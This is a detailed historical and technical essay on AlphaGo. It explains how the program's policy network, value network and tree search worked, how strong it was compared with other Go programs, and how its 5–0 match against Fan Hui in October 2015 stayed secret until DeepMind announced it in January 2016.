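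In December, Wired's Cade Metz described a contest between the two companies, which the American Go E-Journal's *Google and Facebook Race to Solve Go* (2015) also reported. Google would not say what the surprise was. Coulom called Facebook's results "very spectacular" and expected the mixture of networks and tree search to succeed eventually. He thought it unlikely that Google could beat the top players so soon, but he expected a significant step towards it. This forecast is more informative than his ten-year guess of 2014, because he now knew about the networks, the companies and the hint. It was also fairly accurate, since AlphaGo had by then beaten a 2 dan professional but had not yet played a top player. It beat Lee Sedol three months later.

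### January 2016

At the KGS tournament for programs on 10 January, Zen came first, DolBaram second and Darkforest third. According to the organiser's report, *Hundred and nineteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2016), Aya now used a twelve-layer network and HiraBot, a weaker program, also used neural network data. Such networks had become easy to get. Detlef Schmicker, a Go programmer, had released a trained one to the computer Go mailing list in April 2015. Darkforest lost to Zen on time while winning. Tian and Zhu wrote that Darkforest would otherwise have come first, but a win would have tied it with DolBaram on six wins each, and it had lost to DolBaram too.

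The same month, Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen, briefly held 7 dan on KGS, reportedly because it now included a neural network. It ran on one server with two processors. In a poll in the thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, which closed in April 2012, 22 of 27 voters thought a program would hold a steady 7 dan within two years. It took almost four years for a program to reach the rank even briefly.

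HAL 90210 reported in the Guardian column *No Go* (2016) that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, posted a link to the updated Darkforest paper on the morning of 27 January, the day of DeepMind's announcement. He wrote that his researchers were "getting close" to teaching computers to win at Go, according to The Next Web's *Google trumps Facebook in building AI that can win at Go* (2016).

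### A reasonable estimate on 26 January

A reader of this research could have estimated when programs would catch up with the weakest professionals. If those professionals play at about 9 dan on KGS, the best public program, Zen19X at 7 dan, was two ranks below them. At Zen's pace from 2009 to 2012, four ranks in three years, it would have caught up in the middle of 2017. But the best public rank had risen only from 6 to 7 dan in the 22 months since March 2014, and at that pace two more ranks would have taken until September 2019. Both dates are earlier than 2020, which Crazy Stone's record had implied. The 2019 estimate is probably too late, since programmers had only just begun adding neural networks to strong programs. Programs would have taken longer to reach the level of the best humans.

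Nobody had publicly shown a network that could judge who was winning well enough to replace or supplement roll-outs. DeepMind called such a network a value network. The idea was old. Maddison and colleagues described networks from the 1990s that learned by playing themselves to predict who would own which territory at the end of the game. The best-known of these, NeuroGo, reached only about 13 kyu on the full board. Tian and Zhu's revised paper suggested training a second network to evaluate positions, but only as future work. An outsider therefore had no evidence that anyone was close to building the missing evaluation function.

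DeepMind needed a separate estimate because its program had reportedly been about 3 dan in February 2015, and its head was aiming for 2016 and had then promised a big surprise. The most natural reading was that the program had won an even game against a professional, though a convincing win over Zen would also have qualified. A careful reader should have put the probability that DeepMind secretly had a professional-strength program at perhaps one in three, and the probability of a 5–0 win over a professional rather lower.

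## How AlphaGo worked and how strong it was in October 2015

By October 2015 DeepMind had a value network good enough to use in play, which nobody outside the company had much reason to expect. AlphaGo was still a Monte Carlo tree search program, but it used one network to suggest moves and the value network to estimate who was winning. Silver and colleagues published the training method, the search rules and the results of many test games, and these show fairly well where the program's strength came from.

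### Predicting expert moves

DeepMind began with a policy network very similar to the one it had published in December 2014. It had 13 layers instead of 12, and it learned from nearly 30 million KGS positions from 160,000 games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan. The input was a stack of 48 grids the size of the board, each recording one fact about every intersection, such as whether it holds an opponent's stone or whether the group there has exactly two empty points next to it.

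Write s for a position, a for the move the human played there, and p(a|s) for the probability the network gave that move. Each training step changed the network's adjustable numbers, σ, a little in the direction that made the human move more probable:

Δσ ∝ ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂σ

DeepMind ran 340 million such steps, each on a batch of 16 positions, which took about three weeks on 50 graphics chips.

The paper's headline accuracy of 57.0%, on positions the network had not trained on, comes from a larger network than the one used in the match, with its answers averaged over all eight rotations and reflections of each position. The match network used one orientation and scored 55.4%, practically the same as the 55.2% that Maddison and colleagues had reported ten months before the match. DeepMind had good reason not to use the more accurate network. It beat the match network in 69% of games without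 search, but in only 5% inside AlphaGo's search, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 5.

Silver and colleagues compared their 57.0% accuracy in predicting moves with 44.4%, the best result from other research groups when they submitted the paper. DeepMind's own published result was much higher. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, gave 44% as the previous record without limiting it to other groups. Readers of the post would have seen a gain of 13 percentage points, but most of it had been public for over a year.

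The tests also show that information about the order of play helps a network predict moves. Given only the positions of the stones, a network the same size as the one used in the match predicted 47.6% of moves. When DeepMind added how recently each stone had been played, accuracy rose to 54.7%. Adding all the remaining information, such as captures and ladders, raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

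The policy network took about three milliseconds to choose a move, which was too slow for AlphaGo's roll-outs, so DeepMind trained a simple predictor that matched small patterns of stones around the candidate move and the previous one. It chose a move in two microseconds but predicted only 24.2% of expert moves.

### Improving through self-play

A network trained this way learns to play like strong amateurs, and it has no way of telling their good moves from their common mistakes. DeepMind therefore made a copy of the policy network and trained it to win. The copy played games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made all its moves more probable if it had won and less probable if it had lost. With z as the result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and ρ as the copy's adjustable numbers, the correction for each move was

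Δρ ∝ z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

This is the earlier formula with the network's own move in place of the human's, and with a minus sign after a defeat. It reinforces bad moves in games the network won, but good moves are more common in wins than in losses, so the errors tend to cancel over many games. The varied opponents kept the network from learning tricks that worked only against its latest version. DeepMind ran 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games, in one day on 50 graphics chips.

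The self-play network won more than 80% of its games against the network it had started from. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 roll-outs a move. DeepMind's 2014 network had won 11% under those conditions. Facebook's best network won 73%, according to a paper from the same month DeepMind submitted its own, so the two companies were closer at this stage than the comparison with 2014 suggests.

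In DeepMind's tournament, AlphaGo's own imitation network won 55% of its games against Pachi running 400,000 roll-outs, well above the 11% that Dean (2026) attributes to it in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*. Its prediction accuracy was almost identical to that of the 2014 network, and the paper doesn't explain why it played so much better. Facebook's results showed the same pattern, so prediction accuracy seems to be a poor guide for comparing the playing strength of networks from different training runs.

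Silver and Hassabis wrote that the self-play network could defeat state-of-the-art Go programs without search. The only such result in the paper is against Pachi, which was four ranks below Crazy Stone and Zen. An 80% win rate against the imitation network corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points. The imitation network was rated 1,517 without search, so the self-play network would be at roughly 1,760 or a little higher, compared with 1,888 for Zen. That is remarkable for a program that never looks ahead, but probably still somewhat below the best programs.

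During the match, AlphaGo's search took move suggestions from the imitation network rather than the stronger self-play network. This worked better, presumably because humans play a wider variety of promising moves, while training to win concentrates on a single best one. DeepMind used the self-play network to produce training games for the value network.

### Judging who is winning

The value network takes a position and returns a number from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to +1 (a certain win). DeepMind trained it to estimate the average result when the self-play network plays both sides from that position onwards, because the ideal target, the result under perfect play, is unknown for most Go positions.

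DeepMind first tried to train the value network on the KGS games, using every position and the final result of its game. This failed because positions from the same game were not independent. An average game contributed about 184 positions, each differing from the one before by a single stone and all labelled with the same result, so the millions of positions came from only 160,000 game results. The network could reduce its error by memorising individual games and their winners, without learning what a winning position looks like. This is called *overfitting*, and it showed in the network's mean squared error, which was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones.

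The cure was to use only one position from each game. That needed far more games than the KGS collection contained, so DeepMind generated over 30 million by self-play. It made each training example as follows:

1. Pick a random number U between 1 and 450.
2. Let the imitation network play both sides for the first U − 1 moves.
3. Play one legal move completely at random.
4. Let the self-play network play both sides to the end.
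5. Save the position just after the random move, together with the final result, and discard the rest of the game.

The imitation network and the random move varied the positions, and the stronger network then played each one to the end to give a fair sample of its outcome. Since no two positions came from the same game, recognising a game no longer helped predict the result. The error was now 0.226 in training and 0.234 on new positions, so the gap had almost disappeared.

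The absolute size of these errors is harder to interpret. When the computer-go mailing list discussed the paper, Detlef Schmicker calculated that an error of 0.37 on a scale from −1 to +1 would mean giving the eventual winner about a 70% chance in a typical position, which seemed high to him. He also noticed that the paper's chart of the value network's accuracy showed errors larger than 0.234. The chart used positions from human games, while the 0.234 came from self-play, which may account for some of the difference. The discussion did not settle the matter, but the comparison between training and test errors holds either way.

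The same chart compares the value network with the average of 100 roll-outs from each position. The network was more accurate than the fast roll-outs at every stage of the game. It was nearly as accurate as roll-outs played by the self-play network, which needed 15,000 times as much computation.

Training the value network took another week on 50 graphics chips. The three stages had to run in sequence, so a single pass took at least 29 days, plus the time to generate 30 million games, which the paper does not give. DeepMind also repeated the self-play stage using an earlier value network, for a small gain in strength. If the match version included this second pass, its training must have begun by the end of August 2015. Eric Jang, a former DeepMind robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo as a private project, said in a 2026 interview (Dwarkesh's *Eric Jang*) that the original effort took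 a whole research team and millions of dollars. He said the same work now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing.

### How the search used the networks

For every move a in a position s of its search tree, AlphaGo stored three numbers. P(s,a) is the probability that the policy network gave the move, N(s,a) is how often the search has tried it, and Q(s,a) is the average result of those tries, again from −1 to +1. Each simulation follows the move with the highest sum of Q and a bonus, u, where

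u = 5 × P × √(total tries of all moves) / (1 + N)

The bonus u is large for moves to which the policy network gives a high probability, and it shrinks as the search tries them. DeepMind chose the constant 5.

Suppose the search has passed through a position 100 times and tried three moves:

| Move | P | N | Q | u | Q + u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 79 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.20 | 19 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
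| C | 0.006 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

B's bonus is 5 × 0.20 × 10 / 20 = 0.50, which gives it the highest total, so the next simulation tries B. A has a higher average than B, but the search has already tried it four times as often. C has the highest average, but from only two tries, and the policy network gave it a very low probability. The older rule, with its bonus of √(2 ln n / m), would have chosen C by a wide margin because it doesn't include P. It would also have had to try each of the 250 or so legal moves at least once.

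When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo judges the position there in two ways. The value network gives its estimate v, and a fast roll-out plays the game to the end and returns a result z. The program mixes them:

V = (1 − λ)v + λz

In the match λ was 0.5, so the value network and the roll-out counted equally. Suppose the simulation through B ends in a position that the value network scores at 0.30, and the roll-out from there is a loss. Then V = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.35. B's average falls from 0.10 to 0.08, and its total from 0.60 to about 0.56. That is still higher than A's total, so B gets the next simulation too. If B keeps doing badly, the search soon goes back to A.

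When its search time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often in its simulations, because a few lucky simulations can raise a move's average result but add little to its count. It resigns if its best move's estimated chance of winning is below 10%. It has no stored library of opening moves.

AlphaGo's networks were several orders of magnitude slower than the simple move predictors in other programs, so its search, like that of DeepMind's 2014 experiment, continued without waiting for their output. Ordinary processors handled the tree search and the roll-outs while graphics chips ran the networks on a queue of positions. The search added a position to the tree and to the policy network's queue only after reaching it about 40 times, and a quick pattern-based predictor supplied provisional probabilities until the network's output was ready. Even so, AlphaGo evaluated thousands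 of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

### The tournament

DeepMind measured AlphaGo's strength in a private tournament against the best available Go programs, at about five seconds a move. The single-machine version won 494 of 495 games. In another set of games, the other programs started with four handicap stones, and AlphaGo still won 77% against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. The ratings were:

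| Player | Processors | Graphics chips | Elo rating | Rating with four stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, distributed | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | – |
| Fan Hui | – | – | 2,908 | – |
| AlphaGo, single machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 | – |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | – | 1,929 | 2,526 |
| Zen | 8 | – | 1,888 | 2,413 |
| Pachi | 16 | – | 1,298 | 1,756 |
| Fuego | 16 | – | 1,148 | – |
| GnuGo | 1 | – | 431 | – |

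The 494 wins are a poor measure of the gap between AlphaGo and the other programs, because a program could win nearly every game whether it was six ranks stronger or ten. The handicap games measure it better. White kept the usual 7.5 points of komi in them, so four stones amounted to three free moves, not the four that Silver and Hassabis mentioned in their post. Those three moves raised Crazy Stone's rating by 597 points, or about 200 each. At that rate, the 961-point gap between Crazy Stone and single-machine AlphaGo equals nearly five free moves, and the gap for Zen nearly six. AlphaGo on one machine was therefore roughly five ranks stronger than the best commercial programs, which already held 6 dan on KGS.

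AlphaGo's level relative to humans is much less certain. The only games linking its rating to human ratings are ten between the distributed version and Fan Hui, five formal and five informal at faster speeds. AlphaGo won eight of them. DeepMind added these games to the tournament results and ignored the differences in thinking time. At the usual 95% level, eight wins in ten are compatible with anything from equal strength to a lead of almost 500 Elo points. Ten games against a 2 dan professional, two of them lost, cannot establish the claim in the paper's discussion section that AlphaGo played "at the level of the strongest human players".

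The tournament may also have failed to expose some of AlphaGo's weaknesses. AlphaGo had no special mechanism for complicated life-and-death fights or for races between groups to capture each other, and Petr Baudis, who wrote Pachi, argued on the computer-go list that it mostly compensated with good intuition. Aja Huang, who shared first authorship of the *Nature* paper with David Silver, replied that AlphaGo's success against Crazy Stone and Zen, even when it gave them four handicap stones, suggested that it might be much better at tactics than they were. Baudis answered that those two programs were themselves bad at such fights, so games against them would leave some mistakes unexposed. The handicap results therefore don't show how AlphaGo would cope with a strong tactician.

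### Which components mattered

DeepMind also entered versions of AlphaGo with parts removed. All ran on one machine with 48 processors and eight graphics chips:

| Policy network | Value network | Roll-outs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| Yes, without search | No | No | 1,517 |
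| No | No | Yes | 1,457 |

Removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's Elo rating by 813 points, removing the roll-outs lowered it by 713, and removing the value network lowered it by 474. Darren Cook noted on the mailing list that any two of the three parts were enough to beat Crazy Stone and Zen.

The crude roll-outs contributed more than the value network, even though the network judged positions more accurately. Silver and colleagues explain that the two complement each other. The value network estimates how a game between strong players would go, but it can be wrong about an exact sequence of captures. A roll-out plays weak moves but reaches a real final position and scores it correctly. When their errors differ, the average is better than either alone. The version that used both won at least 95% of its games against the versions that used only one.

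The number of points lost by removing a part depends on what else is in the program, so it is not a fixed measure of that part's contribution. Adding the value network to a version with only roll-outs gained 620 points, but adding it to a version that also had the policy network gained 474. Likewise, adding the policy network gained 959 points without the value network and 813 with it. DeepMind also reassigned the graphics chips for each version. The full program used two for the policy network and six for the value network, while the version without a value network used all eight for the policy network.

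The second row of the table is for a policy network joined to a tree search with ordinary roll-outs. Both research groups had called this combination the obvious next step in 2014, and Facebook built it into Darkforest. DeepMind's version was 487 points stronger than Crazy Stone, or about two to three ranks. Darkforest, with 44 graphics chips and more time per move, was a rank weaker than Crazy Stone on KGS. These comparisons use different scales, so the gap between the two programs is uncertain, but they seem to have been at least three ranks apart despite combining the same two methods. Some of the difference probably comes from the search. Darkforest waited for its network and then considered only a few moves, whereas AlphaGo did not wait and never ruled a move out completely.

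### One machine or many

The version that played Fan Hui ran on many machines. One machine held the search tree and sent positions to the others, which ran the roll-outs and the networks. This distributed version won 77% of its games against the single-machine version and all of its games against other programs, but DeepMind did not test it with a handicap.

A separate set of games at two seconds a move shows how strength depended on hardware. A *thread* here is one of the simulations running at the same time:

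| Version | Threads | Processors | Graphics chips | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single machine | 1 | 48 | 8 | 2,203 |
| Single machine | 8 | 48 | 8 | 2,665 |
| Single machine | 40 | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| Single machine | 40 | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| Single machine | 40 | 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| Single machine | 40 | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| Distributed | 12 | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| Distributed | 24 | 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
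| Distributed | 40 | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| Distributed | 64 | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

Going from one graphics chip to two added 557 points, presumably because a single chip could not run both networks fast enough. The gains then shrank quickly, to 112 points from two chips to four and 40 from four to eight. The match version used about 25 times as many processors and 22 times as many graphics chips as the single machine, and was 250 points stronger. That is a little over 50 points for each doubling, about half of what Grace found for MoGo in her study of earlier programs. DeepMind's largest version had 60% more hardware than the match version and won 53% of the games between them, which could easily be chance.

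So the large cluster does not explain why AlphaGo was so far ahead of other programs. Even with one graphics chip, its rating was about 250 points above Crazy Stone's, although the time per move was different in the two sets of games. (The other programs could not have used graphics chips anyway, and each ran on the best hardware it supported.)

The cluster probably mattered a great deal for the match. DeepMind's ratings imply that the distributed version should have won 79% of its games against Fan Hui and the single-machine version 47%. That gives the cluster about a one-in-three chance of winning all five games, and the single machine about a one-in-forty chance. The calculation is partly circular, because Fan Hui's games helped to set the ratings, and it assumes that both versions would gain equally from longer thinking time. But it suggests that if DeepMind had used a single machine,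 either side could have won the match.

### What was new in AlphaGo

Most of AlphaGo's methods were already public, including the tree search and the policy network. The self-play training used REINFORCE, a standard algorithm from 1992, and the search bonus was a variant of one from 2011. Programs for backgammon and Scrabble had long stopped simulations early and estimated the result with an evaluation function.

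This slightly disappointed Baudis, who wrote on the computer-go list the day after the announcement that "no really new ML models had to be invented". He had wondered whether a strong program would need networks with a different structure, perhaps a built-in procedure for reading out fights step by step. AlphaGo used plain convolutional networks, and Baudis thought the huge computing resources behind them were a big part of its success. Ten years later, Dean, who teaches the program in a reinforcement learning course at Cornell University, similarly described it as a combination of "fairly standard pieces", put together at very large scale and with careful engineering.

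Coulom (2016), in *Game Over*, a message to the same mailing list, called the value network the most original idea in the paper. Another programmer wrote that it did what computer Go had failed at for more than 20 years, and what Monte Carlo tree search had been designed to avoid. The idea was not entirely DeepMind's own. A member of the list recalled that Schmicker had written there in February 2015 about training a convolutional network to predict the winner. But nobody outside DeepMind seems to have had a way to do it without overfitting, which required training on only one position from each game, a strong network to play the games, and enough hardware to play 30 million of them.

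In the component tests, single-machine AlphaGo led Crazy Stone by 961 points with the value network and by 487 without it. About half of the lead thus came from the value network, which was the new idea, and about half from a better implementation of a combination that researchers had already proposed in public. That implementation still deserves a good deal of credit. Baudis added in a second message that he had not meant to belittle AlphaGo, since anyone who had tried to run a tree search on a cluster knew how hard it is to turn more hardware into better play. He thought that the paper had, if anything, undersold how well DeepMind's approach used computing power during training.

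It is unclear how much of that computing power AlphaGo needed. Baudis wanted to know how much worse a smaller value network, trained on fewer games or on several positions from each game, would perform, because an individual programmer would struggle to afford even a tenth of DeepMind's budget. The paper gives Elo ratings for 20 combinations of networks, threads and chips, but none of them used a value network trained on less data.

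## The Fan Hui match and the 110 days before it was announced

In DeepMind's tournament, AlphaGo played only other programs, none of which could play an even game with a professional. After the tournament, the company invited Fan Hui to its London office to find out whether AlphaGo could, as Hassabis explained on Google's blog on the day of the announcement. DeepMind also wanted a neutral referee, and Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, suggested the association's treasurer, Toby Manning.

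*Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (Diamond and Manning, 2016) reports that Manning played AlphaGo himself during the preliminary discussions and lost by about 17 points. He thought it was clearly of dan strength, but he noticed what looked like a couple of elementary errors and doubted that it could match a professional. He and Fan Hui both said in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, a set of interviews from *Nature*, that they had expected Fan Hui to win.

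DeepMind seems to have been unsure too. Hassabis said afterwards that AlphaGo was "stronger than perhaps we were expecting", according to Le Roux's (2016) AFP story, *Game over? Computer beats human champ in ancient Chinese game*. He may have been modest about the 5–0 win, but before the match DeepMind had told Manning only that AlphaGo could probably beat any publicly available program. If the company learned during the match that its program was of professional strength, it knew this about 110 days before the public did, counting from the last game to the announcement.

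### Ten games in five days

Fan Hui played a formal game every morning and a faster, informal one every afternoon. He chose the time limits and playing conditions in advance, and the two sides agreed that only the formal games would decide the match.

In the formal games each player had one hour, followed by three 30-second periods of *byoyomi*, the overtime system used in Go. A player in byoyomi uses up a period only by taking more than 30 seconds over a move, and loses the game after using up all three. The informal games had no main time, so both sides played in byoyomi from the first move.

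They used an ordinary wooden board, because playing on a screen feels different. Aja Huang placed AlphaGo's stones and entered Fan Hui's moves into the computer, and another DeepMind employee pressed the clock. Silver and colleagues list all ten results:

| Date | Winner of the formal game | Winner of the informal game |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October | AlphaGo, by 2.5 points | Fan Hui |
| 6 October | AlphaGo, by resignation | AlphaGo |
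| 7 October | AlphaGo, by resignation | AlphaGo |
| 8 October | AlphaGo, by resignation | AlphaGo |
| 9 October | AlphaGo, by resignation | Fan Hui |

All the informal games ended in resignation, so AlphaGo resigned twice.

(Diamond and Manning give the margin of the first game as 1.5 points, but 2.5 is almost certainly right. Under the Chinese rules used in the match, a player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the empty points they surround. The two scores normally add up to 361, so they differ by an odd number. After komi of 7.5, White can win by 0.5, 2.5 or 4.5 points, but not by 1.5 unless some points belong to neither player.)

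Manning discussed the formal games with Fan Hui and Huang, then wrote comments on them. Hajin Lee, a Korean professional, added some later. The first game was quiet. Fan Hui did well out of an invasion but then relaxed, and AlphaGo made a large gain in one corner and narrowly won the endgame. By the end, Fan Hui had used up his hour and was in his last overtime period, while AlphaGo had used about 45 minutes.

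After this Fan Hui changed his strategy and fought more. In the second game AlphaGo made a mistake in a complicated opening sequence, but he missed the reply that would have captured six stones. In the third, AlphaGo gave away a very large corner for too little and played one move that Manning called "particularly crass". Fan Hui could then have secured the game with a solid move. He overreached instead, lost his advantage, and was so upset with himself that he went out for a walk.

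Fan Hui lost the fourth game because he saved a group of stones he should have given up, which left a weakness elsewhere that AlphaGo exploited. In the fifth, he wasted a move at a critical moment, attacked a large group without success, and resigned when he was more than 20 points behind.

On this reading, Fan Hui had real chances in at least two of the five games, and the match was closer than the score. But much of the analysis comes from Fan Hui himself, and a player who has just lost can usually point to the move that lost him the game. He explained that people get tired, feel pressure and sometimes make very big mistakes, whereas AlphaGo was so stable that it seemed "like a wall". If he was right, his blunders were part of the difference in strength, and he would probably have made others in a return match.

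After the second game, Fan Hui also said he would do better with more time, partly because AlphaGo played quickly and left him little time to think during its turns. Both his wins came in the fast, informal games, which suggests the opposite. But this could easily be chance, because if AlphaGo's two losses had fallen at random among the ten games, both would have been in informal games 22% of the time.

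Hassabis's blog post mentions only the 5–0 score, while the paper also gives the 8–2 score, which includes the games that didn't count. Fan Hui had agreed beforehand which games would count, so 5–0 is the correct result of the match, but 8–2 is better for estimating AlphaGo's strength.

### Who knew

Diamond phoned Manning to ask whether he was free from 5 to 9 October and, when Manning asked for details, replied "I can't tell you". DeepMind told Manning about the match only after he had signed a non-disclosure agreement. To keep him independent, it sponsored the 2016 London Open, a Go tournament, instead of paying him. Fan Hui presumably accepted similar confidentiality terms, since he did not talk publicly about the match until the announcement.

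Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* described the match as private, with just a few spectators. One was Tanguy Chouard, an editor at *Nature*. The introduction to his March 2016 report from the Lee Sedol match, *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*, mentions that he saw AlphaGo beat a professional the year before. The match he saw took place about a month before *Nature* formally received the paper, so DeepMind must have been in touch with the journal by early October. He was probably there so that the journal would have its own witness to the result, since referees can check a paper's methods but cannot replay a match.

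The group was not small. Silver and colleagues' paper has twenty authors, two of them at Google in California, and its acknowledgements name another thirteen people:

- Fan Hui and Manning
- two people who gave advice
- two who worked on the visuals
- seven who reviewed the paper before publication

Including Chouard and Diamond, 35 named people knew at least that the match had taken place, though some may have learned of it late. The journal's referees and an unknown number of other DeepMind employees also knew.

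More people found out towards the end. Lee Sedol had agreed to his own match, and AFP's story on the day of the announcement includes a statement from him. Hajin Lee, who was also secretary general of the International Go Federation, had heard enough about AlphaGo to give it an even chance against Lee Sedol. Schaeffer, Fotland and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio commented in articles published that day, so reporters had probably shown them the results in advance. Coulom had apparently seen the paper early too. When he broke the news to the computer-go mailing list, he wrote that he had read it, and other members took most of an hour to find a copy.

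### The hint Hassabis gave after twelve days

Hassabis came closest to giving the secret away. His remark about "quite a big surprise", which reached the press in late November, appears in *Transcript of Demis Hassabis Interview with Dario De Toffoli* (De Toffoli, 2015), dated 21 October, twelve days after the last game. De Toffoli, who had known Hassabis since they competed at the Mind Sports Olympiad in 1997, suggested that there might be a surprise about Go, and Hassabis agreed that there would be one in a few months. De Toffoli may have heard something, or he may simply have known that DeepMind was working on the game.

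The American Go E-Journal and other outlets attributed the remark to an interview with the Royal Society. The question and answer they printed are nearly the same as De Toffoli's, apart from an added "I can't talk about it yet". Hassabis may have said the same thing twice, but it seems more likely that reporters misidentified the interviewer.

On 21 October, three weeks before *Nature* received the paper, Hassabis already expected to make the news public in "a few months". The announcement came 98 days later. Later in the same conversation he mentioned the company's *Nature* paper of February 2015, on a program that learned to play Atari video games, and said that other big announcements would follow. DeepMind had apparently decided by then to publish its Go result in *Nature* as well.

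People who had signed agreements said less. The British Go Association's treasurer had spent a week in October watching AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. When Re/code reported the hint on 20 November, the association passed the story on to its members. Its *Go is the Game Machines Can't Beat* calls the story "an interesting article" and quotes the opening, which describes Go as a game that machines still can't crack.

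The details seem to have stayed secret until the last days. On 25 November Kierulf, who followed computer Go professionally, wrote that he knew of nothing from Google except the hint. The outsiders who discussed the subject in public that autumn didn't mention Fan Hui or a match.

### The 110 days

The paper gives the dates on which *Nature* received and accepted it, and these divide the delay into three parts:

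| Stage | Dates | Days | Who mainly set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the paper | 9 October to 11 November | 33 | DeepMind |
| Peer review and revision | 11 November to 5 January | 55 | The journal and its referees |
| Preparing publication | 5 January to 27 January | 22 | The journal |

DeepMind had no obvious reason to hurry or stall in the first stage. Its tournament was over, but it still had to add Fan Hui's ten games to the ratings and write up the results, and a month is not long for that. The second stage was short for a leading scientific journal, especially since it included Christmas. The dates do not show how much of that time the referees spent reading and how much DeepMind spent revising.

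The last stage is the hardest to attribute to either the journal or DeepMind. Journals choose their own publication dates, but authors can ask for a particular week, and DeepMind had a video, a blog post and the announcement of the Lee Sedol match ready for the day. Julian Schrittwieser, one of the paper's authors, wrote in Coulom's mailing-list thread that the release date had been fixed "for some weeks". This is consistent with a date agreed soon after the paper was accepted on 5 January.

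In a broader sense, DeepMind controlled nearly all of the delay, because it could have announced the result whenever it liked. Research groups in this field often put papers online before peer review. DeepMind had done so with its Go network in December 2014, ahead of the 2015 conference that accepted the paper, and Facebook did so with Darkforest in November 2015. If DeepMind had released its manuscript on the day *Nature* received it, the public would have found out 77 days sooner, after 33 days instead of 110.

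### Reasons for the silence

The people involved said little about why they kept quiet. Hassabis gave no reason in October. Schrittwieser wrote that the paper had been "in the works for quite a while", which explains why the news came out that day but not why nobody could mention the match earlier. In the Go forum thread *Facebook is developing a Go AI*, a poster called mumps argued that Google didn't control the timing because it depended on when *Nature* accepted the paper, but nothing in the thread shows that he had inside knowledge.

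Still, the journal is the best explanation for the delay. *Nature* gives journalists its papers a few days early under an embargo, a promise not to publish before a set time, and a result loses much of its value to the journal if newspapers have already reported it. DeepMind also had a good scientific reason to wait for peer review. It was about to claim something most people thought was years away, and Go players had laughed at Hassabis's forecast in February. Independent review, an outside referee for the match and an editor watching it all made the claim harder to dismiss.

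The match against Lee Sedol may also have contributed to the delay. DeepMind announced it on the same day as the paper, so it had already reached an agreement with him. Negotiating in private was surely easier, and naming the next opponent made the announcement a bigger story. But there is no evidence that the negotiations delayed the announcement, and the paper came out 22 days after acceptance, which left little time for a long wait.

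Competition is the least convincing of the likely motives. According to Business Insider's *Google's British AI startup beat Facebook in the race* (2016), Yuandong Tian of Facebook had spoken in December of a "friendly rivalry" and of the pride that would go to the first company to conquer Go. A company that feared losing such a race would announce early. DeepMind stayed silent for two months after Facebook's paper appeared, while the press described the two as roughly equal competitors. It must have been fairly confident that nobody would overtake it before January, and it had good reason to be, since anyone could check Darkforest's rank on KGS. The one competitive advantage of secrecy was that rivals could not yet copy the value network, but DeepMind published the method in full as soon as the journal was ready.

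### Zuckerberg's post

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, posted about Go hours before DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win. Inverse's *Google's A.I. Beats Facebook in Race to Win* dates his post to Tuesday night, about twelve hours before the announcement, while HAL 90210 dates it to Wednesday morning. Both are right, because DeepMind announced the win in the early evening of Wednesday 27 January in London, and twelve hours earlier it was early morning there and still late on Tuesday in California.

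The British Go Association's *Mark Zuckerberg (of Facebook natch) posts about Go* reproduces the opening of Zuckerberg's post. He wrote that in six months his researchers had built a program that could choose a move in a tenth of a second and still play as well as systems that had taken years to build. He added that Tian sat about 20 feet from his desk. The BBC ran a story on Facebook's progress, and for half a day Facebook appeared to be leading.

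Some people on the computer-go list wrongly concluded that Google had rushed out its announcement in reply to Facebook. *Nature* had accepted the paper three weeks before. Schrittwieser answered that a journalist seemed to have asked Facebook for comment a day earlier, which suggests that Facebook was reacting to Google. Reporters with an embargoed paper routinely ask other experts about it, and Tian's group was an obvious choice.

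An anonymous source, who was partly guessing, told Business Insider that people in Facebook's AI team knew the announcement was coming. The source believed that Zuckerberg knew too. Business Insider also reported that Facebook might have rushed out the new version of its paper, which contained several typos. But Facebook would have wanted to update the paper anyway to add Darkforest's third place in the KGS tournament of 10 January. It is harder to explain why Zuckerberg chose that night to write about third place in an online Go tournament. He probably knew that DeepMind was about to announce something, though not necessarily that it had beaten a professional 5–0, since it would have been odd to boast about "getting close" if he had known the score.

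## The announcement and who was surprised by what

DeepMind partly ended its silence on 27 January. It posted a free copy of the *Nature* paper and the records of the five formal games on its website, and announced that AlphaGo would play Lee Sedol in Seoul in March for a million dollars. That evening Aja Huang told the computer-go mailing list, where authors of Go programs discussed their work, that the match would show whether there was finally a program stronger than any human.

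DeepMind did not release the code or let anyone play against AlphaGo. One programmer immediately asked to see it on KGS, where he thought it must be 9 dan. According to the Taipei Times, Hassabis said that a version might go online, but the match came first. DeepMind also withheld the records of the five informal games, two of which Fan Hui had won. Hideki Kato, who worked on Zen, wondered why, since losses are much more informative than wins.

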